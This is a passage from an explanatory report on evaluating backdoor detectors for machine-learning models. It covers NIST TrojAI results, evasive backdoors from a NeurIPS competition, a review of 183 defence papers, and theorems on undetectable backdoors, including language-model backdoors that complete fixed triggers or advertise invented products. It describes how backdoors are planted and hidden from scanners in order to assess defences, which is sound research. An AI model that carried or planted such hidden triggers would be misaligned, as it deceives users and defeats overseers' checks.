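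The models in all three sets were produced the same way, so each round tested detectors on new models similar to the training models. NIST gradually made the task harder by releasing fewer training models, in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored.

### Two ways to score a detector

The leaderboard at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives model $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being backdoored, and $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, its loss over $N$ models is

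$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that.

Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored adds a loss of 2.3, and giving it 0.999 adds 6.9, although the verdict is the same. Teams therefore spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. In a round on models that detect malicious PDF files, one team submitted a detector that output only two values, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest loss in the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958, which is consistent with flagging all 60 backdoored models and 5 of the 60 clean ones. Another entry from the same team ranked the models better, with an AUC of 0.992, but had a higher loss of 0.244. The programme eventually made AUC its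 main measure.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every clean model 0.90 and every backdoored model 0.99. Its AUC is 1.00, but its cross-entropy is 1.16, much worse than guessing, because it assigns a high probability of a backdoor to every clean model. A perfect AUC is therefore less useful than it sounds to a buyer who has only one model to check and nothing to rank it against.

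The table gives some of the trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues report. The teams came from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington (IUB) and the research institute SRI International.

| Round | Models in test set | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | IUB | 0.71 | 6.19 |
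| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | IUB | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 504 | IUB | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | Purdue | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Agents in a lava grid, August 2023 | 296 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | SRI | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |
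| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The full list covers 17 of about two dozen detection rounds. Reese and colleagues present these as rounds where trigger inversion worked acceptably, so the list probably omits some of the method's failures. Even so, the results vary widely. IUB's loss of 6.19 is about nine times the loss from guessing, which means its detector often gave high probability to the wrong answer.

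The network-traffic models distinguish ordinary traffic from the traffic of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Their input is the first 784 bytes of a session, treated as the pixels of a 28-by-28 image. The evaluators put the trigger in the content of ordinary traffic and kept the labels correct. SRI's detector had a cross-entropy only slightly better than that of guessing.

The perfect scores on language models come from only 12 models. A detector that gave the right verdict a probability of 73% every time would have a loss of 0.32, so the detectors ranked the models correctly but without high confidence. The round also had no holdout set, so there was no check on what teams might have learned from repeated submissions.

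The backdoors in that round were also easy to find, because the trigger and the response were fixed phrases that a backdoored model tended to complete when given the first word. After "mercury", for example, one model would always continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. BAIT exploits this kind of regularity. In a later round, NIST trained language models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it. The trigger is still a fixed phrase, but the response changes with the question. The 17 rounds with trigger-inversion results do not include this later round.

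### How far the scores carry over

NIST warns on the leaderboard's documentation page that a score applies only to the dataset tested and does not indicate a detector's general quality. The evaluators examined this in two ways, using detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021.

They first compared each detector's results on the three sets of models from the February round. A joint team that included Purdue and Rutgers submitted three early versions of its detector that did very well on the training set but poorly on both secret sets. Its next version did worse on the training set and better on the secret sets, which suggests that the team had reduced overfitting. None of the teams examined did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have revealed much about the test set.

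The evaluators then ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the rest. SRI's February detectors also did poorly on the two earlier rounds. Some of the Purdue–Rutgers detectors from February also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, so a detector can generalise to some extent. However, all three rounds were on image classification, and moving from images to text usually took the teams substantial new work.

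To find out which models detectors tend to get wrong, the evaluators trained a decision tree for each good detector to predict its success from how NIST had trained the model. Well-known architectures and datasets usually made little difference. The number of training rounds, the batch size and the learning rate mattered considerably, and detectors tended to do worse on models with few classes.

A supplier can change all of these settings without planting anything, so buyers have reason to worry about them. But the evidence for any particular setting is limited. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million combinations, of which they could analyse about 300.

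A detector's settings can matter too. The evaluators retrained one strong detector with 128 different learning rates and ran each version on 119 models. About 10% of the results were wrong, and these errors occurred over much the same range of learning rates as the correct results. The detector would have misclassified some models at any setting, so the change in learning rate did not cause all of the errors.

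The test's design also affects which kind of method looks best. NIST trained models from random starting weights where it could, which made weight analysis harder than it is on fine-tuned models. It fine-tuned all its language models because training even small ones from scratch would have cost too much.

### Combining several teams' detectors

Detectors from different teams make different mistakes, so a combination can do better than any one of them. The evaluators fed the outputs of several detectors into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the forest on models of known status and tested it on the holdout models. The table gives the cross-entropy.

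| Detectors combined | Images, December 2020 | Sentiment, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A selected few from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |

Most of the gain over the single-team results probably comes from the variety of methods. A random forest also lowers the cross-entropy by correcting poorly calibrated probabilities, even when the detectors all provide the same information, but the single-team results come from random forests too. In the image round, five detectors did about as well as all 17, so the approach can work with fewer detectors. It still requires similar models whose status is known, which a buyer checking one unfamiliar model may not have.

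### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST normally rejected a backdoored model if its trigger was unreliable, but an attacker may accept an unreliable trigger. One that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and planting it may take fewer poisoned samples.

Reese and colleagues therefore tested existing detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. For a question-answering round in August 2023, NIST had required backdoors to score above 0.75 out of 1 for success. The weaker backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers reran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models, and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores did not lose noticeably more than the others.

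The results for the language models were very different. In the official round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detector from each of the top four teams scored a perfect AUC. The evaluators re-ran these four detectors on 12 models whose triggers all missed that threshold. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing.

There are only 12 of these models, so two or three could account for much of a detector's drop. The word "low" may also be misleading, since a backdoor that works 90% of the time would count as low. If some of the backdoors were that reliable, the result is more worrying, because it would mean that slightly weakening a backdoor can be enough to hide it.

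Rejected models may have flaws other than unreliable triggers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), a public collection of leftover models, warns that these models may be poorly trained. The evaluators kept only models that did well on clean inputs, which makes poor training less likely but does not rule it out.

### Backdoors built to evade detectors

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, some entrants had to build hard-to-detect backdoors and others had to try to detect them. The test was less strictly blind than TrojAI's, because entrants received the test networks and only the labels were secret. Entrants were limited to five submissions on the final test set, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page.

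*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers made 3,000 image classifiers for the detection track, half of them with backdoors. To make the backdoored networks, they started from clean ones and penalised changes that would make the result look different from a clean network. They also trained each backdoored network to ignore patterns that merely resembled its trigger.

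In a separate track, entrants built evasive backdoors. Each team had to supply 200 networks for reading handwritten digits, with specified triggers that worked more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors, whose highest AUC was 0.94 for ordinary backdoors, 0.74 for the organisers' own evasive ones and 0.49 for the winning entry.

The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector's AUC below 0.5, where a defender could reverse the detector's scores and do better than guessing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the organisers' backdoors after allowing for this.

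For the final round, the organisers used one of the top three evasive methods to train 1,000 new digit-recognition networks, half of them backdoored. The table compares three established scanners with the best new entry. Neural Cleanse and ABS search for triggers, while MNTD classifies a network by its outputs.

| Detector | AUC, detection track | AUC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
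| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Best new entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

Two of the established scanners did no better than chance on the evasive backdoors, but new detectors separated the backdoored networks perfectly from clean ones. Hiding a backdoor from known scanners had evidently left traces that other methods could find. The winner of the detection track used simple weight statistics, and one of the two perfect entries in the final round used a neural network that took the weights directly as input.

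Mazeika and colleagues regard this as good news for defenders, but the order of events favoured the defence. The attackers had to commit to a method before the new detectors were tested on it, and they could not respond. The detection track also supplied 1,000 labelled training networks, half of them backdoored by the methods used in the test, whereas defenders rarely have examples of an unknown attacker's work.

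Detecting a backdoor was also much easier than locating its trigger. In another track, entrants had to mark the position and shape of the trigger in networks known to be backdoored. The best entry averaged 28%, measured as the area shared by the marked region and the real trigger divided by the total area they covered together.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A clean model can also respond to a small pattern as if someone had planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues often call these natural trojans "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent. Their example is a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. If most of the schools in its training data have a football pitch and few military bases do, it may classify any site with a pitch as a school. An army could exploit this by building a pitch on a base.

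To find such models, the evaluators first took every team's best detector in each of 12 rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. This gave 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share varied between rounds, with 36 of 252 in the sentiment round of March 2021 but only 1 of 108 in the image round of September 2022.

To see what the suspects had in common, the evaluators compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. Half of the 36 suspects from March 2021 were trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. In several rounds, the suspects had also received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist doctored inputs.

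The second finding is awkward because NIST had made its models resistant to adversarial examples partly to keep scanners from mistaking such examples for backdoors. The reason for the link is unclear. These comparisons do not show that the suspect models have a weakness an attacker could use, since several detectors might share a bias against unfamiliar models.

A more direct test used the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. For both clean and backdoored models, the evaluators searched for patches that would make a model misread a sign. They varied the patches' size and position. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the planted triggers.

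Large patches worked on almost all the models, as expected, since they can act as the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign worked less reliably. On backdoored models, some succeeded more than 80% of the time, but many of these had recreated the planted trigger. When a successful patch was aimed at a class that had a planted trigger, it produced the same wrong label as that trigger in 73% of cases and often looked like it.

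After the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The pattern also mattered, since almost all small patches showing random noise or an unrelated sign worked less than 10% of the time.

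Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses differ in kind from planted triggers and did not distort the programme's scores. The test supports the first conclusion better than the second because it used the round with just one suspect among 108 clean models. It therefore provides little evidence about why so many detectors raised false alarms in rounds such as March 2021.

The evaluators also tried to find natural weaknesses without any detector. They trained a classifier on satellite pictures of about 60 types of site and checked whether its error rate within a type depended on something irrelevant, such as cloud cover or the time of day. If $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates under two conditions, with $n$ and $n'$ pictures, and $p^*$ is the error rate in both groups together, the score is

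$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

For military sites, the error rate between eight and nine o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. The evaluators had searched many time windows for the largest difference, which inflates the score, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a value of 14. The cause of the difference is less certain because the method assumes that attributes such as place and time are independent, which is doubtful for satellite pictures, and nobody changed the time in a picture to see whether the label changed. The evaluators left it to later work to test whether models with higher scores trigger more false alarms.

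### When a false alarm is a real weakness

TrojAI's labels record how NIST trained each model. A scanner that flagged a clean model therefore lost points even if it had found a small patch that reliably changed the model's prediction. This rule is right if the scanner is meant to establish whether a supplier tampered with the model, since a natural weakness is not evidence of tampering.

A buyer deciding whether to put the model in a vehicle needs to know whether it is safe. If a sticker makes the model misread most stop signs, it is unsafe whether or not anyone planned the weakness. Reese and colleagues accept that natural weaknesses can be serious enough to matter in use, and suggest that backdoor scanners could help find them.

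However, a large enough patch will fool most models, so a false alarm is evidence of a useful weakness only if the scanner produces a pattern that is small, works on many new pictures and could appear in the real world. Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion can supply such a pattern.

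## What a review of 183 defence papers found

TrojAI's evaluators checked detectors by running them on newly trained models. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues checked published detection rates for backdoor defences by reading 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 to see how the developers had obtained them, then re-running some of the methods on image classifiers.

### What the papers test

Abad and colleagues collected the papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. This gave 181 papers, with only seven from before 2021 and 99 from 2023 and 2024. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, a removal method from 2018, because new defences are often compared with these two. The 183 papers cover removing backdoors and preventing them during training as well as detecting them, so the counts describe backdoor defence in general.

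| Property of the paper | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Provides source code | About 80% |
| Reports running time | About 5% |
| Reports how stealthy the attacks are | 9 of 183 |

In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues describe the 73% as papers that test *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The weaker wording in the table is probably right, because "only" is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences are tested on three datasets.

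Adaptive attackers appear in about 67% of the papers from security conferences and 55% of those from AI conferences. These figures include weak adaptive attacks, which are common, so the share of papers with a convincing one is probably well below 58%.

BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. Most of the attacks use dirty labels and a visible trigger. Abad and colleagues date the newest of the five most popular attacks, SIG, to 2021, but the paper they cite for it describes a defence, so the date may be wrong. The newest of the five most popular defences for comparison is ABL, a 2021 method for training a clean model on poisoned data. A new defence can therefore outperform the usual defences on the usual attacks without being tested against attacks, or compared with defences, from the last few years. This matters because, as Abbasi and colleagues conclude, many established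 methods work mainly against older attacks, such as those that reuse the same patch on every picture.

An attack can also be stealthy in one respect and obvious in another. WaNet's distortion is hard to see in a picture but leaves clear traces in the network's features, while an attack called Adap-Blend is easy to see in the picture but hard to detect in the features. Testing a defence on five attacks with the same weakness therefore reveals little more than testing it on one.

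Published code does not always work, either. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites a manual check of nearly 750 papers on AI and security from 2013 to 2022. The checkers could run only 46% of the code and data packages provided, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested reproduced the published results. *Landseer* (2026), which tried to combine existing defences, gives some typical reasons. Some defences had no public code, one needed an obsolete version of the software that runs programs on graphics chips, and another worked on its original datasets but not on CIFAR-10.

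### Running the detectors again

For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues chose defences with public, runnable code. Their list contains 16, as the abstract states, but they give the number as 15 elsewhere. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four types of network. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which process images by combining local patterns, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

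The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes the labels a model gives to many pictures. The researchers generally poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences with no attack. They left every defence at its default settings. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, not counting those of Neural Cleanse and UNICORN.

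Narcissus and AdvDoor hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, even without a defence. Narcissus poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, so it can poison at most 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet results below therefore cover only the three dirty-label attacks BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

About half of the 16 methods detect backdoors, triggers or poisoned samples. The table covers five that inspect training data or inputs. Metasift selects a subset of the training data that appears clean, and incompatibility clustering is used to find poisoned training data. BadExpert extracts the backdoor's behaviour from the suspect model and uses it to recognise triggered inputs. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, as percentages averaged over attacks and networks.

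| Method | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 0.5% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | ImageNet-1K, no attack | ImageNet-1K, 0.5% poisoned | ImageNet-1K, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69 | 54 / 41 | 55 / 80 | 0.1 | 14 / 84 | 16 / 98 |
| SCALE-UP | 62 | 62 / 49 | 61 / 78 | 20 | 17 / 79 | 19 / 87 |
| BadExpert | 82 | 81 / 67 | 82 / 88 | 79 | 77 / 58 | 77 / 69 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69 | 69 / 56 | 67 / 80 | No result | No result | No result |
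| Metasift | 13 | 13 / 8 | 12 / 48 | 71 | 71 / 0.1 | 71 / 0.5 |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on both datasets, averaged over networks and poisoning rates. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate over the four poisoning rates was about 70% with spectral signatures and 68% with SCALE-UP, so neither defence made much difference. On ImageNet-1K, the average was above 74% with either defence, probably because the runs that finished were a different mix of attacks and networks.

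### Why accurate models can still have working backdoors

A detector that flags nothing changes neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor, and one that finds nearly all the poisoned samples can have almost the same result. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures and the detector removes 98% of the 2,500 poisoned ones, 50 remain. In the tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis described earlier, 50 poisoned pictures were enough to plant a reliable BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10.

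A low attack success rate can be just as misleading. Metasift cut the rate to 8% on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning, but the resulting networks labelled only 13% of clean pictures correctly, so they probably had not learned the trigger either.

### Why the dataset matters

Spectral signatures probably failed partly because of the number of pictures in each class. A dirty-label attack that poisons 0.5% of CIFAR-10 adds about 250 pictures to a target class of 5,000, which matches one of the original tests by Tran and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the same rate adds 250 pictures to a class of 500, and a rate of 5% adds 2,500, so that about five in six pictures in the target class are poisoned.

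Spectral signatures relies on the poisoned pictures being a minority that stands out from the rest of the class. When they are the majority, the genuine pictures stand out instead, and the method may delete those. On ImageNet-1K, poisoning even 0.5% of the whole dataset makes them the majority, because it adds about 6,500 pictures to a class of about 1,300. The same dataset-wide poisoning rate can therefore mean very different attacks on different datasets.

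Default settings are another likely cause, since developers usually choose them by experiment on small datasets. Abad and colleagues measured how much each defence's attack success rate varies between datasets. If the rates on $k$ datasets are $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and their average is $\bar a$, the score for one setup is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|a_i-\bar a|$$

and they average this over all setups. Rates of 10%, 20% and 90% have an average of 40% and a score of about 33 percentage points. A low score means that the defence is consistent, but not necessarily that it is useful. Three methods for preventing or removing backdoors, Trap-and-Replace, I-BAU and PDB, scored close to zero. On ImageNet-1K, however, clean accuracy was at most 15% with Trap-and-Replace and about 2% with I-BAU, while PDB failed completely.

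Metasift was the only method that did well on ImageNet-1K, with an attack success rate of at most 1.4% and a clean accuracy of about 71%. Oddly, it left the networks almost useless on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset. It is also odd that its accuracy on ImageNet-1K was slightly above the 69% of undefended networks trained on clean data, since Metasift trains on only part of the data. One possible explanation is that the ImageNet networks already had most of their accuracy from earlier training. If so, they depended little on the pictures Metasift selected, and the result is weaker evidence that it can find clean data.

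### Why the network matters

Some of the differences between networks come from the attacks. Without a defence, the Blended attack succeeded 99% of the time on the CIFAR-100 transformers but only 37% to 51% of the time on the convolutional networks. A defence tested only on convolutional networks would therefore seem to stop many attacks that would have failed anyway.

How well a defence works can also depend on how the network processes a picture. Trap-and-Replace tries to confine a backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it cut the attack success rate to about 7% for DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% for the transformer. ResNet-family networks dominate the 183 papers, so developers may have unknowingly tuned many methods to them.

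The choice of network had a smaller effect on the three model scanners that Abad and colleagues tested. These were Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, a 2024 method that adds noise to a model's neurons. The researchers ran each scanner on ten poisoned models per setup. On average, the scanners did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. They detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different networks but missed successful Narcissus ones. UNICORN could not process MNIST's greyscale images without changes to its code.

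This test measures only how often the scanners flag poisoned models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse also flagged many clean models, so a high detection rate alone is not a good reason to trust the scanner.

### Removing the backdoor instead

Among the methods that try to prevent or remove a backdoor, NAD and PDB did best on the two smaller datasets. NAD retrains a suspect model to erase its response to triggers, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor to counteract the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, both kept clean accuracy above 60% and cut the attack success rate to between 20% and 37%, depending on the poisoning rate. These results are clearly better than those of the detectors in the table, but the trigger still works often enough to be useful to an attacker.

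On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, but the average attack success rate was 43% to 50%, even when there was no attack. A network that gives every picture the same label has an accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes. Its measured attack success rate is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. An average near 50% over a few such runs is therefore probably unrelated to the backdoor.

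### Clean models, running time and repeated runs

Most of the 183 papers do not discuss how a defence affects a model with no backdoor. In the new experiments, undefended networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 data averaged 80% accuracy. The average was 69% with spectral signatures and 62% with SCALE-UP.

SCALE-UP does not alter the classifier, so its loss of accuracy presumably comes from rejecting clean pictures. If each rejected picture counts as an error, SCALE-UP rejected about 22% of the pictures that the CIFAR-100 classifiers would have labelled correctly. On ImageNet-1K, the same calculation gives about 71%. An operator could lower these rates by changing the threshold, but SCALE-UP would then miss more triggers.

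Some runs of incompatibility clustering, PDB and AIBD did not finish within ten hours. Some runs on ImageNet-1K still failed after 24 hours, and others needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Several defences took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, possibly because they keep searching for a backdoor that isn't there. This makes large collections slow to scan, since most of their models should be clean.

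The results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets to poison 0.5% of the CIFAR-100 training data for a ResNet-18 model. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. A single run could therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report repeated runs, running time, results on clean models and at least one adaptive attack. They also propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers can compare new methods with old ones without rerunning experiments that take months of computing time.

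### What the re-runs leave open

The re-runs cover fewer than a tenth of the 183 defences, and the requirement for usable code may favour defences by careful developers. But Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably make several methods look worse than they could be. The sample also leaves out journals and other security conferences.

None of the five attacks is tailored to the defence under test, so the experiments do not show how well these methods withstand an adaptive attacker. For detectors that filter training data, attack success rates also do not distinguish between a detector that missed the poisoned samples and one that found most of them but left just enough for the backdoor to survive. True and false positive rates would have distinguished these cases.

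All the re-runs use images. Yan, Mo and colleagues studied language models in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They tested detectors that do well on standard benchmarks on backdoors planted in different ways, and found that the success of trigger inversion depends on how the backdoor is planted. This fits the results on images.

### Reviews of adversarial-example detectors

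No review from 2025 or 2026 seems to re-run detectors of adversarial examples on a similar scale. The closest recent counterpart is *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), which matches defences, including some detectors, to the attacks and datasets on which their developers reported success. This helps readers find methods but does not test whether the results hold. For example, the entry on defensive distillation repeats the developers' success figures, although Carlini and Wagner had broken that defence in 2016.

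An older review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), did include new experiments, which tested eight detectors on four datasets. It predates the detectors for vision-language models described earlier.

Re-tests of single detectors show why a newer comparison would be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examines AmI, a 2018 detector that uses explanations of a classifier's decisions. AmI missed some adversarial examples and was sensitive to its settings. Its original test set contained no clean images, so a detector that flagged every input would have scored perfectly.

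A full comparison would be difficult because little of the code still works. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that try to break these defences, began with 211 papers that had public code and ended with 40 reproducible repositories.

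## What can be proved about detection

Unlike test scores, which cover only the attacks that somebody ran, a theorem can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. However, real models do not always meet those assumptions.

### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compares detecting an altered input with labelling it correctly. The detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on a clean picture $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered picture within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A detector that rejects everything fails this test because it also rejects $x$.

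Tramèr proves that a detector that is robust within $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust within $\varepsilon/2$, on at least the same share of pictures. Given an input $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$ and returns the label if the detector accepts.
2. If the detector rejects, it searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.

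Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $\hat x$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different point $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so any point it accepts there has the right label. The same rule holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

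Conversely, a classifier that is robust within $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust within $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects $\hat x$ if any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it has a different label. For a wrong label to get past this detector, every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ would need that label, including the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$. But the halfway point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right. However, the detector can also reject clean pictures on which the classifier is not robust.

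### Checking a surprising claim

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with the best robust classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr estimates it as at least

$$1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error on clean inputs})$$

One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% against attacks within an $L_2$ distance of 4. If these rates held for all attacks, the construction would produce a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy within a distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. Either the developers had unknowingly made a major advance in robust classification, or the attack they used to test the detector was too weak.

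Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any known one. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

The same check works on newer detectors. NeuroTrace caught at least 89% of fixed attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. If it did as well against every attack of that size, and its classifier were accurate on clean pictures, that would imply high robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.15. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of only 44% for changes of up to about 0.05. The check gives no such reason to doubt the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested against informed attackers. Its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 imply a robust accuracy of at least about 31% at 4/255, where known classifiers reach about 79%.

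None of this proves that a good detector is impossible, because the search in step 2 may take far too long. When the detector is a neural network, no known method can search the region around a picture both efficiently and reliably. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no equally robust classifier is fast enough to use.

Tramèr doubts that extra computing time would help much, because a shortage of training data seems to be the main obstacle to robust classification. Robust training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. The construction needs no extra data, so a strong detector would overcome that obstacle. This argument rests on experience, so a new method could overturn it.

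Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the theorem well. One certified classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector that is fast enough to run has 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Being able to reject an input roughly doubles the size of attack a defence can handle.

The proof works only if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a sticker's size does not. It also deals with one input at a time, so it does not cover detectors that compare batches or track sequences of queries.

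### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

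| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random first-layer weights | Finding a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard |

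The proofs show by reduction that anyone with a successful test could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

A tester who can only query the model cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Reading the weights does not make such an input easier to find, but it may reveal that someone has added something to the model. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, while weight analysis might succeed. The white-box results are stronger because they rule out every efficient test, including future ones.

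However, the white-box results apply to very few models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these results require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained weights do not follow. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, but the proofs do not carry over, so the claim that detection is intractable is only a conjecture for those networks.

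Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for deep networks that holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E)-Q(E)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution a sample comes from, the best possible test identifies the source with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. At a distance of 0.1, this probability is 55%.

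Bogdanov and colleagues show that the distance between honestly trained and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values. The bound requires that the first layer's weights be random and stay fixed during training, that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range.

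This unusual backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. The owner could use the backdoor to make a system treat two different things as the same, but not to choose a label.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, someone without the secret key can efficiently produce adversarial examples at least as strong as the owner's. An undetectable backdoor therefore does not always give its owner an advantage over others.

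### Looking for every possible backdoor

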